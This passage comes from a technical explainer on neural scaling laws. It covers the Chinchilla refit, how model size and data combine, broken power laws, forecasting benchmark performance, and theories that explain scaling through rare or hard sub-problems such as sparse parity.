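| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.04) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| a_N | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.02) |
| a_D | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.05) |
| Exponent of C for model size | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.03) |

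Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. Hoffmann's group had averaged the penalty over runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the search program stopped before it reached the best fit. The published paper also rounded a_D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The early stopping also explains why the confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann's group gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500. In each bootstrap refit, the search barely moved from its starting point, so every refit gave nearly the same answer. Hoffmann's group confirmed the error.

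The sizing advice still holds with the new constants, since the third method now also gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how the original results respond to changes in the analysis and concluded that the guidance is robust. But the uncertainty is still large for training runs of 10^26 FLOPs or more, where Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

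The data exponent is less certain. The original constants imply that halving the data term takes about 11 times as much data. The main refit implies 7 times, and including the five odd runs lowers this to less than 5. In the refit, the shortage of data accounts for about 0.08 nats of Chinchilla's loss, roughly half of what the published constants gave. Including or excluding five runs can therefore substantially change the estimate of how much data an improvement needs, while leaving the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost unchanged.

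### When different constants fit equally well

Even a search that finishes properly may leave the constants uncertain. Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the standard fitting procedure to four published collections of runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered. They looked for other sets of constants that fitted at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. Under the most pessimistic curve, reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic, depending on the collection.

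Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure did not find the best-fitting curves, leaving a penalty between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. But a better search does not always solve the problem. In an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fit whose compute forecasts differed by a factor of 75.

Their remedy is to search the whole space of constants and report the full range of good fits. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. The lowest and highest corners of a block of possible constants then give the block's lowest and highest predictions. If even the best case within a block fits worse than a curve already found, the program discards the block. Otherwise it splits the block and repeats the test. The resulting range shows when a single curve gives a false sense of precision,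 but it is not a confidence interval, because it depends on how much worse than the best fit a curve is allowed to be.

The choice of runs can cause this ambiguity. Many developers train every model in a study at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, often 20. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why such runs cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. Call the ratio k, so that D = kN. The additive formula becomes

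L = E + A·N^(−a_N) + B·k^(−a_D)·N^(−a_D)

If the two exponents are equal, with a common value a, this reduces to

L = E + (A + B·k^(−a))·N^(−a)

The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. For example, if k = 20 and a = 0.35, the sum is 1,101 with A = 400 and B = 2,000, and 1,100.5 with A = 750 and B = 1,000. These two formulas predict almost the same loss for any model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. But at 400 tokens per parameter the sums are 646 and 873, so the predicted reducible losses for a model with a billion parameters are 0.46 and 0.62 nats.

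Real exponents differ slightly, which helps only a little. With a_N = 0.34 and a_D = 0.28, the ratio of the two terms changes by 15% when the model grows tenfold, and noise can easily hide a change that small. Kricheli and colleagues measure the problem with the condition number, which compares the combination of constants that the data determine best with the one they determine worst. For A and B, it grows as 1/(a_N − a_D)^2, a factor of about 280 for Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents and about 3,100 for Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted ones, which are closer together.

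The solution is to train models at widely different ratios of tokens to parameters. For example, Kricheli and colleagues suggest dividing 20 runs equally between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter, with model sizes spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Ratios of 20 and 100 may be too close together, so they advise calculating the condition number for the planned runs before training. Of the 24 published designs they examined, 11 passed their test, including Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, which ranged from 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

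They also compared the two approaches in practice, using models of 5 to 77 million parameters. A narrow set of runs used 12 ratios between 1 and 5, and a broad set combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes. The narrow set gave a closer fit to its own runs, but the broad set predicted new runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the estimated best model size grew as C^0.36 with the narrow set and as C^0.68 with the broad one.

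The advantage is less clear in other data. In ten public collections of training runs, broad subsets beat narrow ones of equal size only about half the time. Runs at a single ratio are also enough for some purposes. A developer who plans to keep the ratio at 20 needs only the combined coefficient, which Kricheli and colleagues show can be determined from those runs. The problem arises when someone uses the same fit to estimate how much a model of fixed size would gain from extra data.

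### Is it really a power law?

All of these repairs assume that the formula has the right shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a curve whose exponent can change along the way. With one change, or break, and data on the horizontal axis, it is

L = E + b·D^(−c0)·[1 + (D/d1)^(1/f1)]^(−c1·f1)

When D is far below d1, the bracketed factor is close to 1 and the exponent is c0. When D is far above d1, the factor approaches (D/d1)^(−c1), so the exponent becomes c0 + c1. The constant f1 sets how gradual the change is. Each additional bracketed factor adds another break to the curve.

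Caballero and colleagues tested the broken curve on a public benchmark of learning curves by fitting it to results from the smaller datasets and predicting results on the larger ones. They compared it with four simpler curves: a power law, a power law with a floor, and two versions that also allow for a flat start. The broken curve gave the best predictions in 69% of 72 image-classification cases and 75% of 20 language cases. No other curve was best in more than 14% of cases in either group.

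A curve with more constants can fit almost anything, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can match any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. Predicting unseen points is a fairer test, but counting how often each curve predicts best doesn't show how large the differences are. In the five language cases that measured the ordinary loss of language models, a power law with a floor missed by 0.03% to 0.17%, the broken curve by 0.04% to 0.10%, and a power law without a floor by 0.6% to 1.7%. Including a floor therefore mattered much more than including a break for language-model loss. Breaks mattered more for image classification, where the broken curve in one case cut the error from about 13% to less than 1%.

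There are also alternatives to the standard formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits loss against compute with two power-law terms and a floor. *Skaling* lets the effects of model size and data interact, as Kaplan and colleagues' formula did. On the full Farseer collection, its error for the most distant predictions is 2.3, about the same as the additive formula's 2.5. When the fit uses only an L-shaped subset of the runs, its error is 1.6 and the additive formula's is 9.8. The choice of formula therefore matters most when the runs cover few combinations of model size and data.

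How wide a range of data we need to tell these curves apart depends on the noise and on how similar the curves are. In the earlier example with a true floor of 1.8, we can take ranges of data that start at a billion tokens, draw a wrong curve through both ends of each, and see how far it misses the true curve in the middle.

| Range of data | Miss if the curve has no floor | Miss if the floor is 1.5 |
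|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 100-fold | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000-fold | 10% | 4.6% |

If losses vary by about 1% between runs, a tenfold range can hardly rule out either a curve with no floor or one whose floor is off by 0.3. A hundredfold range should rule out the curve with no floor, but confidently ruling out the other takes closer to a thousandfold range. Fitting either curve by least squares would spread out its errors and make it even harder to reject.

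No range of measurements is wide enough to rule out a sharp break beyond it. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, and the curve turned sharply downward at about 415 training examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points from about 415 onward, because smaller datasets gave no usable sign of the break.

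### Does loss predict performance on tasks?

People usually care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tests the connection between the two on 36 models from 11 families. It uses a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and data, then fits an S-shaped curve relating loss to test scores. In back-tests, Epoch AI hid the stronger models' results and predicted them from the weaker models' results. For average scores on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, predictions across a tenfold increase in compute were off by a mean of 6 percentage points.

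Performance on single tasks was harder to predict. More than half of the predictions had errors below 10%, but some were far off. Predictions also failed when the weaker models had barely begun to improve, because the flat start of an S-curve shows little about where the steep part begins. Some sudden improvements depend on how the test is scored.

The 2022 forum post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* reported a more pessimistic result. It tested whether the tasks that improved most between a small model and a medium one also improved most between the medium model and a large one. The correlation was about zero for DeepMind's Gopher models, for Google's PaLM, and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

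Commenters objected that many tasks have few questions, so the scores are noisy, and that each comparison involves only a few models. The author replied that noise should produce a negative correlation, because if the medium model scores too high by luck, the gain before it looks larger and the gain after it looks smaller. With equal noise in all three scores and no real differences between tasks, the correlation would be −0.5. One commenter responded that if noise makes the correlation negative, a result near zero suggests that a real tendency for tasks to keep improving is offsetting the noise. The author thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel so closely every time. Converting the percentages to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100% did not change the result.

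The two findings are compatible because averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise, and Epoch AI fitted curves to many models instead of comparing two gains. Researchers can therefore forecast the average fairly well without knowing which tasks will improve next.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, make a stronger case for predictability. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 public models from 21 families. A single combined score, roughly an overall average, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three such scores explained about 97%. Within each family, the main score rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, but at very different rates across families. A tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 to the score for Llama 2 models and 0.13 for OPT models.

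Ruan and colleagues then used these combined scores to predict performance on harder tasks. They accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and they used relatively small models to predict abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly. However, these forecasts start from other test scores. Forecasting a model that does not exist yet also requires knowing how efficiently its family will turn compute into ability, which cannot be learned from the training loss of a different family.

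More recent work has had mixed results. DataDecide, a 2025 project cited by Kricheli and colleagues, tried eight scaling formulas on models trained at 100 tokens per parameter, and none beat a simple baseline that used models of a single size. Kricheli and colleagues include it among the designs that fail their test, but the single ratio may not explain the formulas' poor results, since runs at one ratio can still support predictions at that ratio. They also describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that leaves out the loss and instead estimates the boundary of the benchmark scores that finished models reach at each level of compute.

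## The theory of many rare sub-problems

One explanation for the power law is that a large task consists of many separate sub-problems, a few of which come up constantly and most of which rarely do. A model learns the common ones quickly. Later improvements depend on sub-problems so rare that even a lot of new data contains only a few examples of each.

### Hutter's model

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner whose data exponent could be smaller than the classical 0.5 or 1. Each example in this model has one feature, such as a word, and a label that is always the same for that feature. The learner memorizes every pair, and seeing one feature never helps with another, so it answers correctly if it has seen the feature before and wrongly if it hasn't.

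Let p_k be the frequency of the k-th most common feature. The learner makes an error on feature k if the next example shows it, which has probability p_k, and none of the D earlier examples did, which has probability (1 − p_k)^D. The expected error is the sum over all features:

error = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^D

Each term falls roughly exponentially as D grows, quickly for common features and slowly for rare ones. Now suppose that p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), where the tail exponent α is above zero. After D examples, the learner has probably seen the features with frequencies well above 1/D and missed most of those with frequencies well below it. The boundary is at the rank K where p_K = 1/D, so K ∝ D^(1/(α+1)). The error is roughly the total frequency of everything beyond K:

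error ≈ Σ p_k over k > K ∝ K^(−α) ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

For α = 1, Hutter's more exact calculation gives about 0.89/√D, which is an error of 9% after 100 examples and 0.9% after 10,000.

The shape of the learning curve depends on how the feature frequencies are distributed. If all features are equally common, the error falls exponentially with D, as in Novikov's example. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, and even steeper distributions give something close to that. Many distributions therefore produce power-law learning curves in this model, but an exponent well below 1 requires a long tail of rare features.

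Hutter also considered noisy labels. The loss is then the sum of three terms: a constant floor, a term that shrinks as 1/D as the learner averages out the noise, and the same power law as before. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning but believes it captures a true reason for the observed scaling.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced memorized features with sub-problems, which they call quanta. A sub-problem might be a fact to recall or a procedure such as adding two numbers. They make three assumptions:

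1. A network has either learned a sub-problem or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some sub-problems reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies of the sub-problems follow a power law, p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)).

For the basic derivation, they also assume that each example depends on only one sub-problem, and that learning it lowers the loss on its examples from b to a. The loss of a network that has learned the first n sub-problems is then

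L = a + (b − a)·Σ p_k over k > n

The sum is proportional to n^(−α), because the integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α. The reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor a, therefore falls as n^(−α).

If every sub-problem takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to N, so the exponent for parameters is a_N = α.

For data, suppose that a network needs τ examples of a sub-problem to learn it. A dataset of D examples contains about D·p_k examples of sub-problem k. The last one the network can learn satisfies D·p_n = τ, which gives

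n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

reducible loss ∝ n^(−α) ∝ (D/τ)^(−α/(α+1))

so a_D = α/(α+1). Hutter's model is the case τ = 1. A higher threshold gives a less noisy curve because chance has less effect on which sub-problems reach it.

This argument applies when the network can go through the dataset many times. For a single pass, Michaud and colleagues assume that the number of training steps needed to learn a sub-problem is proportional to 1/p_k, which leads to the same exponent.

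For example, if α = 1 and τ = 10, the hundredth most common sub-problem comes up about once in 16,000 examples, so learning the first hundred takes about 164,000 examples. The remaining sub-problems make up 0.6% of the data. The thousandth sub-problem is 100 times rarer than the hundredth, so learning the first thousand takes about 16 million examples and leaves 0.06% of the data unlearned. Learning ten times as many sub-problems thus takes 100 times the data and cuts the reducible loss tenfold.

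| Tail exponent α | Data exponent a_D | Data multiple to learn 10 times as many sub-problems | Resulting cut in reducible loss | Data multiple to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1,000 | 100-fold | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 10-fold | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 25 | 2.5-fold | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13 | 1.3-fold | 2,000 |

When α is small, the next sub-problems are only slightly rarer than the last, so learning more of them takes relatively little extra data. But halving the loss takes a lot of data, because the model must learn so many of them.

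The model requires that a_D = a_N/(a_N + 1), so a_D must be smaller than a_N, and data must grow faster than model size (s = α + 1). Hoffmann and colleagues' original a_N of 0.339 implies an a_D of 0.253, not far from their fitted 0.285. Michaud and colleagues considered the published exponents too messy to support or contradict the model. However, Besiroglu and colleagues' later refit found a_D slightly larger than a_N, which, if right, means this simple version of the model is wrong.

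### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

In the quantization model, the loss on any one sub-problem stays flat until the dataset reaches τ/p_k examples, then drops all at once. The average loss over all sub-problems still looks smooth because most of the drops are tiny and happen at different dataset sizes. For large n, learning the n-th sub-problem removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. With α = 1, the first sub-problem removes 61%, the hundredth 1% and the thousandth 0.1%. Each doubling of the data also brings more drops than the last. A network that has learned 1,000 sub-problems will learn about 410 more if the data doubles.

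A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with abrupt gains on particular tasks, which Michaud and colleagues also saw in small networks trained on an artificial task. But the score on a task that draws on many sub-problems of very different frequencies should rise gradually.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the theory could help forecast new abilities. If a skill helps to predict one token in a billion and takes 1,000 examples to learn, it should appear at around a trillion training tokens. Those two numbers are hard to estimate before any model has the skill.

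### The "Effective Frontiers" formula

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive the same data exponent from a more general argument. They rank the sub-problems by frequency and look for the boundary between those the model has learned and those it hasn't, which they call the effective frontier. The reducible loss is roughly the total frequency of the unlearned sub-problems, so to find a scaling law, they work out how fast the boundary moves as parameters, data or training steps increase.

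They write the frequencies as p_k ∝ k^(−α'), so α' = α + 1. Their data exponent is

(α' − 1)/α' = ((α + 1) − 1)/(α + 1) = α/(α + 1)

which is Hutter's result and that of Michaud and colleagues.

To test the formula, Zou and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce whichever of 1,000 tokens it received as input. They drew the tokens from a power-law distribution and varied the dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

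| α' | α | Predicted a_D | Measured a_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 |
| 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 |
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 |
| 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 |

Every measured exponent is slightly above the prediction, by about 0.015 on average. A small network trained by gradient descent can therefore have nearly the same exponent as a learner that only memorizes. But Zou and colleagues chose the frequencies and gave the tokens nothing in common, so the match does not show that language has this structure.

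Their framework also relaxes two of the earlier assumptions. First, it lets the number of sub-problems a network can hold grow as N^γ, with γ at most 1, which gives a_N = γα. In their simulation, where N was the width of the hidden layer, γ was about 0.53. A γ below 1 could reconcile the theory with the refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' data, whose two exponents correspond to α of about 0.58 and γ of about 0.6. But it also makes the theory harder to refute, because adjusting γ can explain most mismatches between a_N and a_D.

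Second, the training time for a sub-problem may be proportional to 1/p_k^β instead of 1/p_k. The exponent for training steps is then α/((α+1)β). Zou and colleagues' analysis of simplified deep networks suggests that β is about 2 or more, and their simulations gave values between 1.65 and 2.49. With α = 1 and β = 2, halving the reducible loss takes 16 times as many steps instead of 4. This also affects the data exponent of language models that see each text only once. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.8 on their own artificial task. The two groups used different tasks and optimizers, so β may depend on either.

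Zou and colleagues also argue that the sizing rules of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups are both correct, but that one applies when training steps are the bottleneck and the other when data is. This explanation may be largely unnecessary, since Porian and colleagues closed the gap between the rules by correcting flaws in the training setup.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces, but the exponent doesn't depend much on this. If the error on each sub-problem instead shrinks gradually, as the same function of D·p_k for all of them, the average still falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), provided that each sub-problem's error falls faster than that. Zou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training steps. If the error on each sub-problem falls more slowly, that slower rate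 sets the exponent instead. A measured exponent therefore can't show whether learning is sudden or gradual.

Sub-problems may also differ in how much learning them reduces the loss. Michaud and colleagues consider a case where a network that hasn't learned a sub-problem predicts its token from the token's overall frequency, so rare sub-problems add more loss per example. After the network has learned n sub-problems, the reducible loss then contains an extra term proportional to n^(−α)·log n. The slope still approaches α, but slowly: with α = 0.4, it is only about 0.30 after 1,000 sub-problems. If the benefit per example instead falls with frequency rank k as k^(−g), the loss falls faster, and the data exponent becomes (α + g)/(α + 1).

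The threshold τ, the number of examples needed to learn a sub-problem, matters less. Zou and colleagues show that raising it above one doesn't change the exponent. With α = 1, raising τ from 1 to 100 makes the reducible loss about 10 times higher at every dataset size. Moderate random variation in τ also changes the height of the loss curve but not the exponent. The exponent does change if rarer sub-problems tend to be harder.

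The assumption that sub-problems are independent is more doubtful, because many examples probably involve several sub-problems at once, and one sub-problem may build on another. If a common sub-problem depends on a rare one, the common one's frequency no longer determines when a network learns it. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which hidden rules, somewhat like a grammar, expand each symbol into groups of lower-level symbols over several levels. In the basic version, the learning curve is S-shaped instead of a power law. The data needed to reach the steep part is proportional to m^L, where m is the number of ways to expand each symbol and L is the number of levels.

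The basic model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, although larger networks learn more from the same examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes that both together limit how many sub-problems a network can learn, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. Repeating the text does not help with sub-problems that are missing from it.

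When parameters are the limit, the power law depends on the order in which the network learns sub-problems. Suppose a network has room for n sub-problems and learns a random half of the 2n most common ones. It will miss about half of the total benefit however large n becomes, so its loss won't follow a power law toward the true floor. For the power law to hold, the network has to learn nearly all of the common sub-problems before the rare ones. When data is the limit, a fixed threshold τ produces this order, because common sub-problems reach it first.

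### Where the power law in frequencies might come from

All of these derivations start from a power law in the data and arrive at one in the loss. An obvious candidate for the power law in the data is Zipf's law, the observation that the kth most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. The most common word therefore appears about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third.

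In the notation used here, this means that α is close to zero, so the formula for a_D also gives almost zero. The formula fails when α is exactly zero, because the frequencies of infinitely many words would add up to more than 1. Hutter tried the model on the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appeared only once. The error followed a power law reasonably well at first, then fell faster because the sample contained only a finite number of different words.

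*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects Zipf's law to neural scaling through Heaps' law, according to which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. Hutter's boundary K ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) has the same form. But words don't correspond neatly to sub-problems, because predicting "the" may involve many different skills, and a single grammatical rule can help with thousands of words. Zipf's law therefore makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that the frequencies of sub-problems follow a power law.

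Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to derive the frequencies of sub-problems. Brill represents all possible inputs as points on a grid with many dimensions, and links two neighboring points if the same function gives the right answers for both. Points connected by a chain of links form a cluster, and each cluster is a sub-problem. Brill argues that a general-purpose learner receives its inputs in an essentially arbitrary format, so the links can be treated as random. This makes the grid a case of percolation, a model physicists and hydrologists use to study connected regions in random materials.

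If only a small share of neighboring points are linked, all clusters are finite and separate. Above a critical threshold, a single giant cluster spreads across the whole grid. At the threshold, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size s falls as s^(−5/2), so the chance that a randomly chosen point belongs to a cluster of size s or larger falls as s^(−1/2). Brill takes the rank k of a cluster to be proportional to this chance, which gives s ∝ k^(−2). Since a cluster's size determines how often it comes up, α + 1 = 2, so α = 1 and a_D = 0.5.

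This gives two regimes. At the threshold, learning means working through many clusters of very different sizes, as in the quantization model, and Brill expects similar behavior below it. Above the threshold, the giant cluster dominates, and learning means approximating one function more and more finely. The exponent then depends on how many dimensions the cluster has. Even at the threshold, the model has to approximate a function within each cluster. For nearest-neighbor prediction, Brill calculates that this limits the loss about as much as the rarity of clusters does, but for networks with a common type of unit, rarity should be the main limit.

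The ranking step is questionable. Choosing a random point favors large clusters because they contain more points. If we count each cluster once, the number of clusters larger than s falls as s^(−3/2), so the k-th largest cluster has size s ∝ k^(−2/3). That tail is too heavy for the formula, which needs α above zero. Brill's simulations matched the predicted curves well over 50 random seeds, but they do not settle this point because they grew each cluster outward from a single starting point, which favors large clusters in the same way. They also used nearest-neighbor prediction instead of neural networks. A follow-up project, *Investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data*, uses data from a single cluster, so it cannot test the distribution of cluster sizes either.

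Brill predicts an a_D of 0.5, which is higher than the value in either the original or the refitted version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Brill takes this to mean that language models could still learn somewhat more efficiently from data. The difference could also mean that language has a heavier tail than the percolation model predicts.

Brill suggests that real data is near the threshold because people choose tasks that are worth learning and possible to learn, though nothing in the model itself makes this happen. Far below the threshold, data is close to random and a learner can only memorize it. Learning is impractical far above the threshold because the answer depends on too many variables at once.

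## The theory of hard sub-problems, plateaus and local minima

Michaud and colleagues' model treats all sub-problems as equally difficult, so a sub-problem takes a lot of data only if it is rare. But some sub-problems take a lot of data even if they come up in every example. The examples contain enough information to determine the solution, but the gradient points only weakly toward it.

### Sparse parity

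The standard test case is sparse parity. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares it to a light bulb with n switches, only k of which work. Flipping any working switch turns the bulb on or off, whatever the positions of the others. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to find the k that work. With n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible sets of working switches.

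Identifying the correct set of switches takes very little data. A wrong set predicts the bulb's state correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 17 examples, about one wrong set remains on average. After 30, the chance that any remains is about 1 in 6,600. The number of examples needed grows only as k·log n, so doubling the number of switches adds about three examples.

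A computer can find the answer without checking every set. Each example gives a linear equation in binary arithmetic, so slightly more than 100 examples are enough for Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of removing one unknown at a time.

Gradient descent, by contrast, makes small changes that improve the average loss, so it relies on partly right answers scoring better than wrong ones. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that in sparse parity they don't. Suppose the working switches are 3, 17 and 58, and the learner guesses 3, 17 and 90. This guess predicts the bulb correctly whenever switches 58 and 90 are in the same position, which is half the time. A guess with no working switches is also right half the time, so getting two of the three switches right doesn't improve the score.

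This leads to a lower bound for any learner that sees only averages over the data, each accurate to within some tolerance ε. Computer scientists call such a learner a statistical query algorithm, and noisy gradient descent is one, because a gradient is an average over examples. Each query can rule out only about 1/ε² of the candidate sets. A learner that makes Q queries therefore needs

Q/ε² ≥ c·n^k

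for some constant c that may depend on k. Estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so the learner has to pay with many queries, a lot of data or both.

### The faint slope that networks follow

Real networks do learn sparse parity, because a neuron adds up all its inputs with different weights and responds to the total, rather than guessing a set of switches. This gives it a very weak correlation with the parity of every small set. Barak and colleagues work out the gradient for a single neuron that responds when at least half the switches are on. For the weight on a working switch, the gradient is the neuron's correlation with the parity of the other k − 1 working switches. For any other weight, it is the correlation with a parity of k + 1 switches, which is smaller. The difference, which they call the Fourier gap, shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). The number of examples needed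 to detect this gap grows as one over its square, so finding the working switches takes about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

For example, when n = 101 and k = 4, the slope is about 0.0004 for a working switch and 0.00001 for any other. Each example contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the estimate, so it takes about 3 million examples for the noise to shrink to the size of the larger slope. A learner that instead checked every candidate set would need about 40 examples.

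| Method | Examples needed, ignoring constants | With n = 100 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Check every candidate set | k·log n | about 30 |
| Gaussian elimination | n | about 110 |
| Read the answer from one accurate gradient | n^(k−1) | around 10,000 |
| Train a two-layer network, with a proof of success | n^k·log n per batch | several million |

The last two rows give only the scale for k = 3, because the proofs cover even values of k. When k is odd, the neuron described above has no useful slope, although neurons with other starting weights may have one.

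Barak and colleagues also trained 15 kinds of small network on problems with up to 30 switches, 4 of them working. For every combination of network, problem and batch size, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the number of switches, and the power was higher when more switches worked. The growth became steeper on larger problems.

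The loss curves had a long plateau followed by a sudden drop. Barak and colleagues prove that, for a simplified network and k of 3 or more, the share of training time that passes before the error falls below 49% approaches 100% as n grows.

The network was making progress during the plateau, even though the loss didn't show it. The largest change in any weight grew steadily throughout. If training were a random search, some runs would have found the answer early, but none did in a million trials. Repeated runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they used different examples, so the starting weights mattered more than chance during training.

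A network can sometimes cross the plateau without new data. Barak and colleagues' networks could learn from far fewer than n^k examples when trained with weight decay and repeated passes over the same data. They first memorized the training set and only much later got new examples right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

### Difficulty beyond parity

Sparse parity is an extreme case, chosen because nothing simpler than the full answer helps. Other measures of difficulty cover tasks with more structure.

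*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) studies the search for a single hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. The model is a vector of length 1, and its average loss depends only on its correlation with the hidden direction. At a random starting point, this correlation is about 1/√d, which is tiny when d is large. The information exponent, k, is the order of the first nonzero derivative of the loss at zero correlation, so a higher k means the loss is flatter there. Near zero, the loss falls in proportion to the correlation raised to the power k, and its slope is proportional to the correlation raised to the power k − 1.

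| Information exponent | Examples needed, up to extra logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| 1 | d |
| 2 | d·log d |
| k ≥ 3 | d^(k−1) |

A rough calculation gives the last row. At a correlation of 1/√d, the slope is about d^(−(k−1)/2). The number of examples needed to detect a slope is about one over the slope squared, which here is d^(k−1), the same scaling as for sparse parity. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these amounts are sufficient and necessary, apart from logarithmic factors, when training uses each example once.

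Once the correlation is no longer tiny, the rest of training takes only about d examples. With d = 1,000 and an exponent of 3, the search for the right direction takes on the order of a million examples, and the final descent takes on the order of a thousand.

Many ordinary problems are much easier, though. For a single neuron with a common response function, the exponent is at most 2. Small changes to the response function, which determines how the hidden direction affects the output, can raise the exponent and greatly increase the data needed to find that direction.

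A task can also contain its own stepping stones. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden variables, each equal to +1 or −1, among n inputs:

- z1 + z1·z2 + z1·z2·z3 + z1·z2·z3·z4
- z1·z2·z3·z4

The short function is a sparse parity with k = 4. The long one includes the same parity, but gradient descent can find z1 without the other variables, then use it to find z2, and so on. Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with the leap, which is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the long function and 4 for the short one.

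They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as n^(leap−1), or as n if the leap is 1 or 2. If n = 100 and we ignore constants, the long function takes about 100 steps and the short one about a million. Adding the term z1·z2 to the short function, to give z1·z2 + z1·z2·z3·z4, lowers the leap from 4 to 2 and the estimate from a million steps to about 100.

In one experiment, a network of 300 neurons with 100 inputs learned a sum of four terms. The terms involved 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, and each included all the variables of the one before, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5 new variables. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus between them as the network moved from one saddle point to the next. The lengths of the plateaus roughly matched the sizes of the leaps.

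Abbe and colleagues prove only part of the conjecture. Their proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on a class of functions with normally distributed inputs. It shows the movement between saddle points only when each leap is larger than the last. They also conjecture that if examples are reused, n^(leap/2) different examples are enough for leaps of 2 or more. For a leap of 4 and n = 100, that would be about 10,000 examples instead of a million.

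The difficulty of a sub-problem therefore depends on what else the network can learn from the data. A hard parity becomes easy if learning parts of it also lowers the network's loss on the same data.

### Layers of rules

Language and images have structure at several levels. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies such structure with the random hierarchy model, the basic version of the grammar-like rules described earlier. A class label at the top expands into symbols over L levels. Each symbol can be replaced by any of m groups of symbols, which are synonyms of each other. The network sees only the bottom level and has to work out the class.

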